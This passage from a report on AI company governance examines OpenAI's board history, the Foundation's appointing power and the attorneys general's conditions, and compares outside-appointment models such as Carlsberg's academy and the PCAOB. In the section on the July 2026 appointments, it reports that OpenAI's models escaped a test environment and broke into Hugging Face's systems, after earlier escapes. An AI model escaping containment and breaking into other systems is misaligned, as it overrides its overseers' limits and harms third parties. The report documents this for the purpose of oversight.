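On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. That left four directors, and nobody else had the legal power to replace them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat. The other investors and the employees held interests in a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled.

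Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, which made the staff's threat to leave credible. Sutskever signed the staff's letter three days after voting to dismiss Altman. Reuters reported that some investors were considering suing the board. The crisis also put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many of those who signed therefore had money at stake, apart from any loyalty to Altman. Altman was back within four days, according to The Economist's *Non-profit motives*.

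The staff could all quit, but only the directors they wanted removed could elect new ones, so the two sides had to negotiate. D'Angelo reportedly did much of the negotiating for the board, while Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. They agreed on a board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-CEO of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, and Altman and Brockman did not regain theirs. Altman also accepted an outside investigation. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

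### Did the vote show strength or weakness?

These events are evidence that a self-perpetuating board can act against a chief executive. The directors, not OpenAI's investors, chose the board's members, and four directors dismissed Sam Altman without asking anyone's permission. Directors whom stockholders could replace would have had a strong reason to consult Microsoft first.

But the directors lost despite having full legal control throughout. If they had refused to give way, they would have controlled a company with few staff and perhaps no further money from Microsoft. On this reading, the formal power to dismiss a chief executive fails when the people the company depends on can leave with him.

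This second reading explains the outcome better, though the directors did use their votes to keep Altman off the new board for the time being and to secure an investigation. Of the two directors the staff had suggested, Taylor joined the board but Hurd did not, and D'Angelo stayed although the staff had wanted the whole board to leave.

It is also hard to tell from a single episode how much of the defeat came from the balance of power and how much from how the directors handled Altman's firing. They announced that he had not been consistently candid with them but gave no examples. Employees might have been more divided if they had heard a detailed case. The board could have prepared Microsoft for the news, although Microsoft might then have warned Altman.

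The crisis may have had its most lasting effect on later directors, who know that three of the four people who voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats within days.

### The board grows again

Only Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo now had the right to choose their fellow directors. The law firm WilmerHale finished its investigation in March 2024 and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board that month along with three new directors, whom OpenAI (2024) praised for their experience of leading global organisations. Sue Desmond-Hellmann had run the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman had been Sony's general counsel, and Fidji Simo ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. *OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024), a chart on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists the enlarged board's seven members. All were current or former senior executives or officials,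 and none was an AI researcher.

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined the board in June 2024. In August the board added Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies AI safety. Kolter also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI's announcement, the committee's members then included Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to oversee his own company's safety decisions. Altman left the committee in September, when Kolter became its chair. Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor and BlackRock executive, joined the board in January 2025, according to OpenAI (2025).

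Two of these directors left in 2025. Simo became head of OpenAI's applications business, moving from overseer to manager much as Cuéllar did at Anthropic. Summers resigned in November after the release of his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein.

| Date | Joined | Left | Directors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | | Hoffman, Zilis, Hurd | 6 |
| 17 November 2023 | | Altman, Brockman | 4 |
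| Late November 2023 | Taylor, Summers | Sutskever, Toner, McCauley | 3 |
| March 2024 | Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Simo, Altman | | 7 |
| June 2024 to January 2025 | Nakasone, Kolter, Ogunlesi | | 10 |
| Rest of 2025 | | Simo, Summers | 8 |
| July 2026 | David Vélez, Robin Vince | | 10 |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano | | 11 |

D'Angelo is the only director who has served continuously since before the crisis. Taylor got his seat in the November 2023 settlement. The other nine current directors got their seats through the board that these two formed with Summers, so the settlement still influences who oversees OpenAI.

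### The Foundation appoints its own directors to the company

Until the October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit's board managed OpenAI's business directly. The business, OpenAI Group PBC, now has its own board, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N shares that let it appoint the company's directors. At first, the Foundation appointed all its own directors except Kolter to the company's board, so the people on both boards controlled their own company seats.

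Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that stockholders can remove a company director by a two-thirds vote, but that the other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On a company board of nine, that limit would be three directors.

Other shareholders would find it hard to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, according to OpenAI. If the Foundation had opposed a removal, the other shareholders would have needed about nine-tenths of the remaining shares, which was impossible without Microsoft's support. Later share issues may have changed these proportions. Even if the shareholders removed a director, only the Foundation could appoint a successor.

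### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because they supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Both officials agreed not to object to a plan that kept the nonprofit in control, in return for commitments, several of which concern who may sit on the two boards.

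A memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) preserves the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's sole power to appoint company directors for as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up those shares. The Foundation must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to any change in the company's charter that would remove this power.

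A majority of the company's directors must be independent, which rules out employees and anyone with a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. But the company's board decides who counts as independent. The company must also have a nominating committee of only independent directors, a stricter rule than Anthropic's, which lets a founder sit on the equivalent committee. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public confirmation that OpenAI's committee existed.

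Two conditions limit the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee must be a Foundation director who is not on the company's board, though the chair may attend that board's meetings and receive its papers. A second Foundation director had to be off the company's board within a year. Directors on both boards must take annual training from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers on their separate duties. It seems odd for a company officer to teach directors when to put the Foundation ahead of the company, even with the lawyers present.

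Neither attorney general gained the right to appoint or veto a director. If OpenAI broke the agreement, California could take the dispute to a court in San Francisco. Not For Private Gain argues that the two officials could in principle also step in if the Foundation appointed, or failed to remove, company directors who undermined the mission. To do so, they would have to persuade a court that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties, which is much harder than showing that they missed a deadline.

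### Did OpenAI meet the one-year deadline?

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the Foundation had until 28 October 2026 to have a second director who did not sit on the company's board. It added two directors in July 2026, but put both on the company's board as well. In early September, Not For Private Gain noted that ten months had passed without the required appointment.

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, formerly one of Anthropic's trustees, would join its board and its Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would also join the company's board, but according to the Foundation's announcement he is only a non-voting observer there. The appointment came seven weeks before the deadline. At the end of OpenAI's first year under the agreement, two of the Foundation's eleven directors,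 Kolter and Christiano, had no seat on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of that year.

This clearly satisfied Delaware, which had asked for at least two such directors, including the committee's chair. It is less clear that it satisfied California, whose agreement says that at least one "current" Foundation director, besides the chair, will serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means in office when the agreement was signed in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and Kolter was the only longer-serving director who was not on the company's board. OpenAI itself had written that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone, which suggests that someone would give up a seat on the company's board.

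The stricter reading is possible but seems unlikely to matter. The requirement was meant to provide a second director without a duty to the company, and the *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of OpenAI on most points, accepts that Christiano's appointment met it. OpenAI met the deadline in substance, with the minimum number of such directors.

Adding a director instead of moving one limited the effect. Before July 2026, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. By October, nine of eleven did, only a slightly smaller share.

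### Two bankers and a safety researcher

The two directors who joined in July were David Vélez, who founded and runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who heads the American bank BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, saw their appointment as preparation for a stock market listing, possibly in 2027. Taylor said they would be valuable as OpenAI served more businesses. The OpenAI Foundation also mentioned their commitment to philanthropy and nonprofit leadership, which is relevant because the Foundation gives money away as well as overseeing the company.

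Not For Private Gain points out that both men run businesses that are important enough as OpenAI customers for the company to profile them on its website. A customer might oversee OpenAI strictly, since a bank has good reason to want reliable software. But he might also want a powerful new model sooner, and his own business could benefit if he stayed on good terms with OpenAI's management.

OpenAI announced their appointment on 21 July, the day it disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The two directors must have agreed to join earlier, so the timing is not evidence of how the board responded. Christiano's appointment seven weeks later may have been part of the board's response. The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that his appointment was a public relations move during an uproar over safety, while the Foundation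 presents it as strengthening the governance structure agreed in 2025, and it could easily have been both.

Christiano is well suited to the committee's work. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain had asked for a new nonprofit director with expertise relevant to safety and security decisions, which he has.

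In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on the day of the announcement, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also said that joining the board was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

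A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* argued that AI companies have captured much of the AI safety field, and that by associating himself with OpenAI, Christiano had in effect committed himself not to speak honestly about such companies. His statement is some evidence against this, since he criticised OpenAI in public on his first day. But criticism was easiest then, because directors go on to learn confidential information and have to work with colleagues. His candour after a year or two on the board will be a better test.

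Christiano's appointment does little to widen the group from which AI companies choose their overseers. He has now worked for OpenAI, served as a trustee for its main rival, advised the government on both companies' models and returned to OpenAI as a director. The Foundation says that in his government role he will recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government loses some of his help. A ban on former employees, like Facebook's for its Oversight Board, would have ruled him out and deprived the committee of a member who knows how the company trains its models.

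### What can the two Foundation-only directors do?

Kolter and Christiano have votes on the Foundation's board, which chooses the company's directors, but not on the company's board, which hires and dismisses the chief executive.

Suppose that each board decides by simple majority, and that four of the nine people who sit on both boards want to dismiss the chief executive while the other five do not. The four lose on the company's board by five votes to four. But if Kolter and Christiano agree with them, they have a six-to-five majority on the Foundation's board, which they could use to replace one of the five on the company's board with somebody who agrees with them. The company's board could then dismiss the chief executive by five votes to four.

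Before Christiano joined, the same four directors and Kolter would have had only five of the Foundation's ten votes, one short of a majority. The second Foundation-only seat can therefore decide a dispute, but only when the nine directors who sit on both boards are almost evenly divided. If only three of the nine want a change, adding the votes of the two Foundation-only directors does not give them a majority. The staff could still threaten to leave in any of these cases, as they did in 2023.

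The Safety and Security Committee can require the company to delay or halt a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. In September 2024 its members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. If the only change since then is that Christiano joined, three of the five members also sit on the company's board.

California's memorandum requires the Foundation to give notice before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the only member whose eligibility it restricts is the chair. The Foundation's board could presumably replace Kolter as chair if it disliked his decisions. Until September, it would have needed to find another director without a company seat. Now it could appoint Christiano, though it would be unlikely to choose him if it wanted a chair who was less cautious about risk.

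### Should the same people sit on both boards?

OpenAI says that overlapping boards keep its mission and its commercial success advancing together and "avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who sit on the company's board see its plans and finances first-hand. A wholly separate Foundation board would have to rely on what the company chose to report, and might intervene clumsily in a business it did not understand. Companies commonly put some of a parent's directors on a subsidiary's board for similar reasons.

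OpenAI also describes all its directors except Altman as independent, and claims in *Built to benefit everyone* to have the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The best public evidence for this defence is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that the safety committee had formally requested two delays to models and had caused others by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee requested the two delays, so it is unclear whether the committee overcame commercial pressure or asked for time that management was happy to give.

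Critics reply that the Foundation controls the company mainly through its power over the company's directors, most of whom are also Foundation directors. Foundation directors have a duty only to the mission, while company directors must usually balance the mission against stockholders' interests. The exception is safety and security questions, where the company's charter requires them to consider only the mission. Someone who is trying to raise the company's value in one role may struggle to ask in the other whether the company is growing too fast. Not For Private Gain doubts that even well-informed directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the two roles apart.

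The Foundation's power to appoint directors is meant to hold the company to its charity's purpose, but it could unintentionally become an ordinary takeover defence. As Not For Private Gain points out in a footnote, if directors identified mainly with the company, they would never remove themselves for neglecting the mission, but the Foundation's special shares would still protect them from Microsoft and other large investors.

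The critics also dispute OpenAI's use of the word "independent". Altman is the only director who works for the company, so the boards easily satisfy a narrow definition. But according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's business partners, and D'Angelo holds shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. The report card calls such deals a pattern of self-dealing. The ties alone don't establish that, because directors can recuse themselves from discussions about companies they have an interest in, and experienced technology executives usually have outside interests. But the ties are a reason for someone other than the company's board to decide who counts as independent.

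The Foundation's lack of staff makes the overlap more serious. In September 2026 it still had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it employed anyone to help oversee the company. Its directors are part-time, so they probably depend on the company's employees for most of what they know about it. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a grantmaking organisation and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. His description is strange, given that the attorneys general insisted that the safety committee stay at the Foundation.

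The critics have a stronger case against the overlap between the two boards than against any particular decision. Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that a director put the company ahead of the mission, and the public does not know whether the safety committee heard about the escapes that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI's argument justifies only enough overlap to keep the Foundation well informed. Kolter and Christiano can already follow the company's board as observers, and other directors could do the same.

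The directors could reduce the overlap themselves. If four of the nine who serve on both boards gave up their company seats, the Foundation's board would have six members without a company seat and five with one. Those five could still give the Foundation first-hand knowledge of the business. OpenAI's planned listing would be a natural time to make the change, because new stockholders will want to know who controls the company. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation will keep its appointing power after the listing.

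## Can outsiders nominate or appoint the members?

At Axon, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, almost all members of the oversight bodies were chosen by the company, by sitting members, or by trustees whom the company or earlier trustees had picked. The company could instead let an outside institution, such as a university, government agency or scientific academy, choose some or all of the members.

### Four strengths of outside involvement

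The weakest form of outside involvement is a public call for names, in which anyone can suggest a candidate and the company can ignore the suggestion. An institution with a right to nominate draws up a list that the company has to consider, and under a strict version the company can't choose anyone else. A right to veto lets the institution reject the company's choice without proposing anyone itself. With a right to appoint, the institution fills the seat. The differences matter when the two sides disagree:

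| Outsiders' power | Outsiders want someone the company dislikes | The company wants someone the outsiders dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Public call for names | The company picks someone else | The candidate gets the seat |
| Right to nominate | The company picks another name from the list, or nobody | The candidate gets the seat only if the company can go beyond the list |
| Right to veto | The company proposes someone else | The candidate doesn't get the seat |
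| Right to appoint | The candidate gets the seat | The candidate doesn't get the seat |

The order is only approximate. An institution that can submit a binding list of two names has more influence than one that can veto a single candidate but must accept the next. A company can bypass a nomination or a veto by leaving the seat empty, unless the rules set a deadline for filling it.

AI companies have mostly gone no further than a public call for nominations, which Facebook used when it recruited its Oversight Board. Anthropic's employees, who are hardly outsiders, can block a choice for one board seat, but only if a committee objects first. The attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring set conditions on who could serve but gained no say over which people were chosen. Investors have had more influence than other outsiders. They elected one of Anthropic's directors until the company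 went public, and Microsoft had a non-voting board seat at OpenAI for a time.

None of the rules that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have published lets an independent outside institution appoint a member. Another leading developer might have agreed to this privately, but keeping it private would be odd, because the main benefit to the company would be public trust.

### Northeastern's experts on call

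Northeastern University has tried assembling the experts itself and having companies bring them questions. Its Institute for Experiential AI launched an AI Ethics Advisory Board in July 2022 with 44 members. The university's *Northeastern launches AI Ethics Advisory Board to help chart a responsible future* says that a company will contact the board, which will choose the members best suited to the question to form a small committee and resolve it. Unlike Axon, which chose its first eight advisers, the company doesn't choose who advises it.

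However, a company that relies on Northeastern's board chooses whether to consult it and, unlike Axon, has not promised to consult it about anything. Cansu Canca, one of the co-chairs, said at the launch that the board was "not a review board or a compliance board".

Companies can also ignore the board's advice, according to TechTarget's *New AI ethics advisory board will deal with challenges*, although the board may publish its recommendations if the technology is risky. Axon's advisers lacked this power because their non-disclosure agreements covered products in development. But the prospect of publication may discourage the companies with the most to hide. Nigel Duffy, who used to lead AI work at the accounting firm EY, expected some companies to stay away because they would rather discuss sensitive subjects, such as bias, in-house.

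The companies presumably pay, though the launch announcement doesn't mention fees. Campus Technology's *AI Ethics Advisory Board Offers Guidance on How to Develop and Deploy* (2022) lists the board among the institute's consulting services, and a Northeastern University brochure (2023) advertised it as "on-demand", next to corporate membership. An adviser that sells its services has a reason to keep clients happy, but that reason is weaker if it has many clients, since losing one then costs it little.

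The Institute for Experiential AI (2025) was still offering the board's guidance in February 2025. It is unclear how many companies have used it or whether any changed a product because of it. The board might have handled many cases confidentially, or very few. Until that is known, the board is better evidence that a university can recruit experts than that companies will accept their oversight.

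The group includes people from the Mayo Clinic and the healthcare provider Kaiser Permanente, but TechTarget described it as essentially academic, with a core drawn from Northeastern's own faculty. Duffy thought it could be most useful if it connected companies with the people their systems affect, which is close to what 42 organisations asked of Axon's board in 2018.

### The academy that chooses Carlsberg's owners

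The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters has had a much stronger power since 1876, when the brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation to support science and asked the academy to choose its board. In a letter quoted in the Carlsberg Foundation's *The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters* (2024), he explained that the academy was the only institution in Denmark free of "non-scientific motives and influences". The Foundation later inherited his brewery and must still hold at least 51% of the votes in the brewing company, Carlsberg A/S.

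Under the Carlsberg Foundation's charter, the academy elects all five directors from its own Danish members. Each serves for five years and can stand again, and one term ends each year. Directors must retire at the end of the financial year in which they turn 70. Those elected since April 2012 must also leave after serving 15 years. Three of the five come from the academy's natural sciences class and two from the humanities and social sciences, according to the Carlsberg Foundation's *Board of directors* (2025).

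The academy also approves the directors' pay, and nobody can change the charter without its consent. But it can't change the charter alone. The Foundation's directors must unanimously support a proposal before the academy votes, and the state's supervisory authority must approve the result. The charter gives the academy no power to dismiss a director mid-term, so if nobody leaves early, the academy needs three annual elections to replace a majority of the board.

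Carlsberg's arrangement also avoids some of the overlap found between OpenAI's two boards. Danish guidance recommends that most of a foundation's directors stay off the boards of its subsidiaries. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Good foundation governance* (2026) reports that only two of the Foundation's five directors sit on the board of Carlsberg A/S. The Foundation departs from the guidance at six other subsidiaries, which have the same board as the Foundation.

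The academy isn't financially independent of the people it elects. Every year the Foundation must give it a grant, ostensibly to protect its independence, but the Foundation's directors decide the amount. If the academy depended on the grant, it might hesitate to vote those directors out. The academy also has permanent free use of three floors of the Foundation's building in Copenhagen, which the directors can't threaten to take away.

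A more obvious weakness is insularity. The academy has about 500 members, roughly three-quarters of whom can vote and stand for election. Copenhagen Business School (2022) noted that all the Foundation's chairs had been male professors until Majken Schultz, also a professor, took over in 2022.

A dispute at Aarhus University illustrates the risk. Two physicists there published a paper in *Nature* in 2016, and the Foundation gave one of them a million-kroner grant. Three colleagues in their department questioned the results, and the paper was later retracted over an error in the data analysis. Flemming Besenbacher, who then chaired both the Foundation and the brewery, was also a professor in the department. In emails to the head of the university, he called the critics "baboons" and accused them of disloyalty.

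Besenbacher apologised after a newspaper published his remarks, and he withdrew permanently from judging applications from the university's natural sciences faculty, according to Omnibus' *Besenbacher disqualifies himself following case on scathing comments about AU researchers*. The chair had supported a researcher from his own department against other colleagues in a quarrel that had nothing to do with the brewery. A scientific academy that elects only its own members will often put people in that position.

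Under Carlsberg's charter, the academy also elects two of the five members of the committee that supervises the brewery's research laboratory. It chooses from nominees whom the Foundation's directors submit on the recommendation of Carlsberg A/S's executives. Copying this part of the arrangement would therefore give a company the first say over the candidates, even though an outside body elects them.

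### The American audit regulator

Companies pay the audit firms that check their accounts. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee these firms. It gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, the power to appoint the board's members, and the audit firms have no vote.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the SEC appoints the board's five full-time members after consulting the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary. Members serve staggered five-year terms and can serve at most two. Exactly two members must be current or former certified public accountants, and an accountant who chairs the board must have been out of practice for at least five years. Members can't receive money from an audit firm, apart from a fixed pension. Under the original law, the SEC could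 dismiss a member before the end of a term only for "good cause".

The Supreme Court struck down the "good cause" protection on 28 June 2010 (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, 2010). The president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for good cause, and the commissioners could dismiss the board's members only for good cause. The court held, by five votes to four, that two layers of protection left the president with too little control. The SEC has since been able to dismiss members at will.

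The SEC used this power in 2021. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders had called for it to replace the entire board, alleging "capture by partisan and corporate interests", according to JD Supra's *Chair Gensler Overhauls PCAOB*. The next month the SEC, under a chair appointed by President Biden, removed the board's chair and invited candidates for all five seats. SEC commissioners Peirce and Roisman objected, warning in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce and Commissioner Roisman on The Commission’s Actions* (2021) that replacing the board with every change of administration would defeat the purpose of staggered terms.

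The next administration did much the same. President Trump's SEC chair, Paul Atkins, pushed out the board's chair in July 2025. *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (Ho, 2026) reported that the SEC named four new members on 30 January 2026 and that two sitting members had to leave before their terms ended. Richard Chambers, an adviser at an audit software company, called such dismissals almost "a rite of passage for each new SEC chair" in CFO Brew's *SEC chair taps four new PCAOB members* (2026).

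The board's policies have changed with its members. The previous board adopted several new rules and imposed record fines. Its successor has proposed dropping some 2024 quality control standards, including a requirement that the largest auditors have an outside expert evaluate their quality control systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the new board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

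This isn't necessarily capture, because an elected government can reasonably want regulators who share its views. People who thought the old board was too strict will welcome the change. But the staggered terms were supposed to make such changes gradual, and they don't do that unless members are protected from dismissal.

The law has also done less to prevent insularity than its limit on accountants might suggest. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, retired from EY in 2019 after 40 years at the firm. This satisfies the five-year rule, but EY is one of the firms the board inspects. Ho notes that the SEC's chief accountant also spent decades at EY.

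### One unaffiliated member on research ethics boards

American universities and hospitals that run federally funded research on people generally need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that can reject a study or require changes. The main federal regulation, the Common Rule, requires each board to have at least five members, including at least one who has no other affiliation with the institution and no immediate family member affiliated with it.

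This requirement governs where a member comes from but doesn't give any outsider the right to choose one. The hospital can appoint a retired teacher it likes and replace her if she proves difficult, much as the board of OpenAI's company decides for itself which directors count as independent. She has only one vote on a committee that decides by majority, and the committee can meet without her because the quorum requires a majority of the members and at least one non-scientist, who may be an employee.

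Unlike most AI ethics panels, research ethics boards can reject a covered study without being overruled by the institution's managers. A single outsider on such a board may therefore matter more than a whole panel of outsiders at a company that is free to ignore them. She can ask awkward questions before a binding vote, and her colleagues may find it harder to approve a study without much scrutiny if they have to explain it to her.

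### Proposals for AI bodies

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier are fairly cautious about outside involvement in their guide to designing AI ethics boards. They consider having the board itself or the company's directors appoint later members. They say the public could suggest candidates, but they don't discuss letting an outside institution appoint any. They also doubt that governments would fund such a board, and see the company or philanthropists as the plausible funders.

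Another of their ideas, an external ethics board that contracts with several companies, could still support outside appointment. Serving several companies would let the board build up expertise and spread its costs. The board could also be harder to capture, because no single company would provide all its income. Northeastern's board has roughly this form, without the binding contracts. However, the companies would have to agree on who appoints the members, and they might prefer a lenient appointer.

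Schuett and colleagues also suggest that a company could let its ethics board appoint one or more of the company's directors. Anthropic's Trust, which the company described publicly later that year, has a similar power. The same legal method would work just as well for an outside institution. A company could give a university or an academy a share like the Trust's, with a right to elect one director, and state in its charter that nobody can cancel the share without the holder's consent.

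A third suggestion is a "meta oversight board" (unrelated to the company Meta), a central organisation that would oversee the ethics boards of several AI companies. It could keep a list of qualified people or confirm appointments. But somebody would have to appoint its members, and if the companies did, they would still be choosing their own overseers indirectly.

More recent demands have concerned who should sit on a board rather than who should choose its members. For example, Not For Private Gain asked for a safety expert on OpenAI's nonprofit board. The group had no right to propose anyone, so OpenAI could have ignored the request.

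### Capture by the appointer

The main objection to outside appointment is that members may be captured by whoever appoints them instead of by the company. The PCAOB's history supports this. Audit firms don't appoint its members, but members can lose their seats when a new administration takes office. A government that appointed an AI company's overseers could use them to punish the company if it disliked it, or to press for military uses the company had refused. This is a practical concern for Anthropic, which the US government blacklisted at points in 2026.

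Universities and academies have interests too. A university might want research grants, computing power or jobs for its graduates from the company whose overseers it appoints. Carlsberg's academy has taken money from the Foundation for generations without obviously losing its independence, but it chooses who controls a brewery, and disputes over a brewery are unlikely to test that independence much.

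One reply is that an appointer with its own agenda can still be useful if that agenda differs from the company's. A safety agency that wanted more work for its inspectors would have a selfish motive, but its appointees would probably still look closely at the company's models. The reply fails when the appointer and the company want the same thing, for instance when a government and a developer are both in a hurry to beat a foreign rival.

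A second reply is to separate the power to appoint members from the power to dismiss them. The Danish academy and the SEC both choose five people for staggered five-year terms, but the academy needs three years to replace a majority, while the SEC named four new members in one day. Most of the difference comes from the SEC's power to dismiss members early. The American ruling concerned the president's control of officials who exercise government power, so it wouldn't normally stop a company and a university from agreeing that members can be dismissed only for misconduct.

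Protecting members from dismissal also protects those who turn out to be lazy or foolish. Besenbacher kept his post as chair after his emails came out, and the academy had no evident power to remove him before his term ended. This drawback is probably acceptable for a body meant to resist pressure, especially if terms are short enough for the appointer to correct a mistake.

The most common remedy in designs of this kind is to split the seats among several appointers. Suppose each institution independently has a one-in-five chance of coming under the company's influence. If one institution fills every seat, the company has a 20% chance of controlling the board. If three institutions each fill a third of the seats, the company must influence at least two of them to control the board, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. With five institutions filling equal shares,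 the chance falls to about 6%.

These figures optimistically assume that the institutions come under the company's influence independently. Three universities that all want the same company's research money could easily give way together, and so could three agencies whose heads the same president appoints. Splitting the appointments also increases the risk if each institution is more likely than not to give way. Having appointers with different sources of money and different superiors therefore matters more than having many appointers.

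The Carlsberg charter divides control of the three board seats at the Museum of National History at Frederiksborg. The monarch appoints a museum expert, the director of the royal collection at Rosenborg automatically becomes chair, and the third seat belongs to a director of the Carlsberg Foundation, so no single source controls a majority. Tying a seat to an existing job also means that nobody can give it directly to a friend, although whoever chooses the holder of that job indirectly chooses the board member.

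Splitting seats among several institutions could work less well on the board of an AI company. Members may act as delegates of the institutions that appointed them, sharing confidential plans with those institutions or holding back from helping colleagues. If one institution is slow to fill its seats, the others gain votes, as happened when the Trust left one of its seats on Anthropic's board empty. A rule could prevent this by having another named institution fill any seat left empty past a deadline of, say, 90 days.

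The company would probably still choose the appointing institutions at the start, and it could pick three that it expected to be friendly. Each should therefore be an institution that the company has little power to reward and cannot later replace. If the company can move a university's seats to another university after a critical report, the university and the people it appoints have less freedom than its right to appoint would suggest.

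## What does research on other boards show about selection?

Four AI companies are too few for statistics, but researchers have spent decades comparing how thousands of boards at ordinary companies choose members and how those boards behave afterwards. Nearly all of this work is limited by the fact that selection methods aren't assigned at random. A company whose chief executive picks the directors probably differs from other companies in many other ways, any of which could explain the results.

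### A chief executive on the nominating committee

Large companies usually leave the search for new directors to a nominating committee of the board. *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (Shivdasani and Yermack, 1999) studied what happened when the chief executive took part, using data from American companies between 1994 and 1996. It counted a chief executive as involved if he or she sat on the committee, or if the company had no committee, because the chief executive presumably then did much of the choosing.

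Shivdasani and Yermack found that companies whose chief executive was involved in choosing directors appointed fewer independent outsiders and more "gray" directors, who are outsiders with a conflict of interest. When these companies did appoint an independent director, share prices reacted less favourably than they did to similar appointments at other companies. These independent directors were also more likely to sit on many other boards, a practice that investor activists dislike.

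This doesn't show that the committee seat caused the weaker appointments. A dominant chief executive might get both the seat and a friendly board because nobody dares to object. The share price reaction is also only investors' guess about a new director, before that person has done anything. Still, it suggests that investors trusted the label "independent" less when the chief executive had helped choose the director.

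Companies were already removing chief executives from director selection in the 1990s, and stock exchange rules later pushed most of the remaining companies to do the same. Anthropic's president sits on its nominating committee, which is closer to the older practice of involving chief executives, although the committee can challenge the trustees' choice for only one seat.

### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

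Chief executives can influence appointments without sitting on a committee. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) point out that chief executives at least approve the list of candidates, whom shareholders almost always elect. The researchers therefore ignored the formal procedure and called a director "co-opted" if he or she joined the board after the current chief executive took office. A board's co-option is the share of its directors who are co-opted.

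Tern, an invented company, has seven directors at the end of 2026. Its chief executive joined the board in 2017 and took the job in 2020.

| Joined the board | Years on the board | Co-opted? |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 | No |
| 2015 | 11 | No |
| 2017 (the chief executive) | 9 | No |
| 2021 | 5 | Yes |
| 2022 | 4 | Yes |
| 2024 | 2 | Yes |
| 2025 | 1 | Yes |

Tern's co-option is 4 ÷ 7, or about 0.57. If the director who joined in 2012 retires and Tern appoints a replacement, it rises to 5 ÷ 7, or about 0.71.

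Coles and colleagues also used a version of the measure that gives long-serving directors more weight, since they may have more influence. Tern's four co-opted directors hold most of the votes, but they have served only 12 of the seven directors' combined 46 years, so by this measure Tern's co-option is 12 ÷ 46, or 0.26.

Suppose that six of Tern's seven directors, all but the chief executive, are independent in the usual sense. Only two of those six were on the board before the chief executive took over.

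The real data cover about 1,500 large, medium and small listed American companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were independent, but 47% had joined the board under the current chief executive.

Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive after the company's shares perform badly. Coles and colleagues found that this link was almost two-thirds weaker when co-option was one standard deviation above its average, an increase of about two seats on a board of seven. The same increase went with about 3% more spending on buildings and equipment and 7% higher pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 a year. The extra pay did not depend more closely on results.

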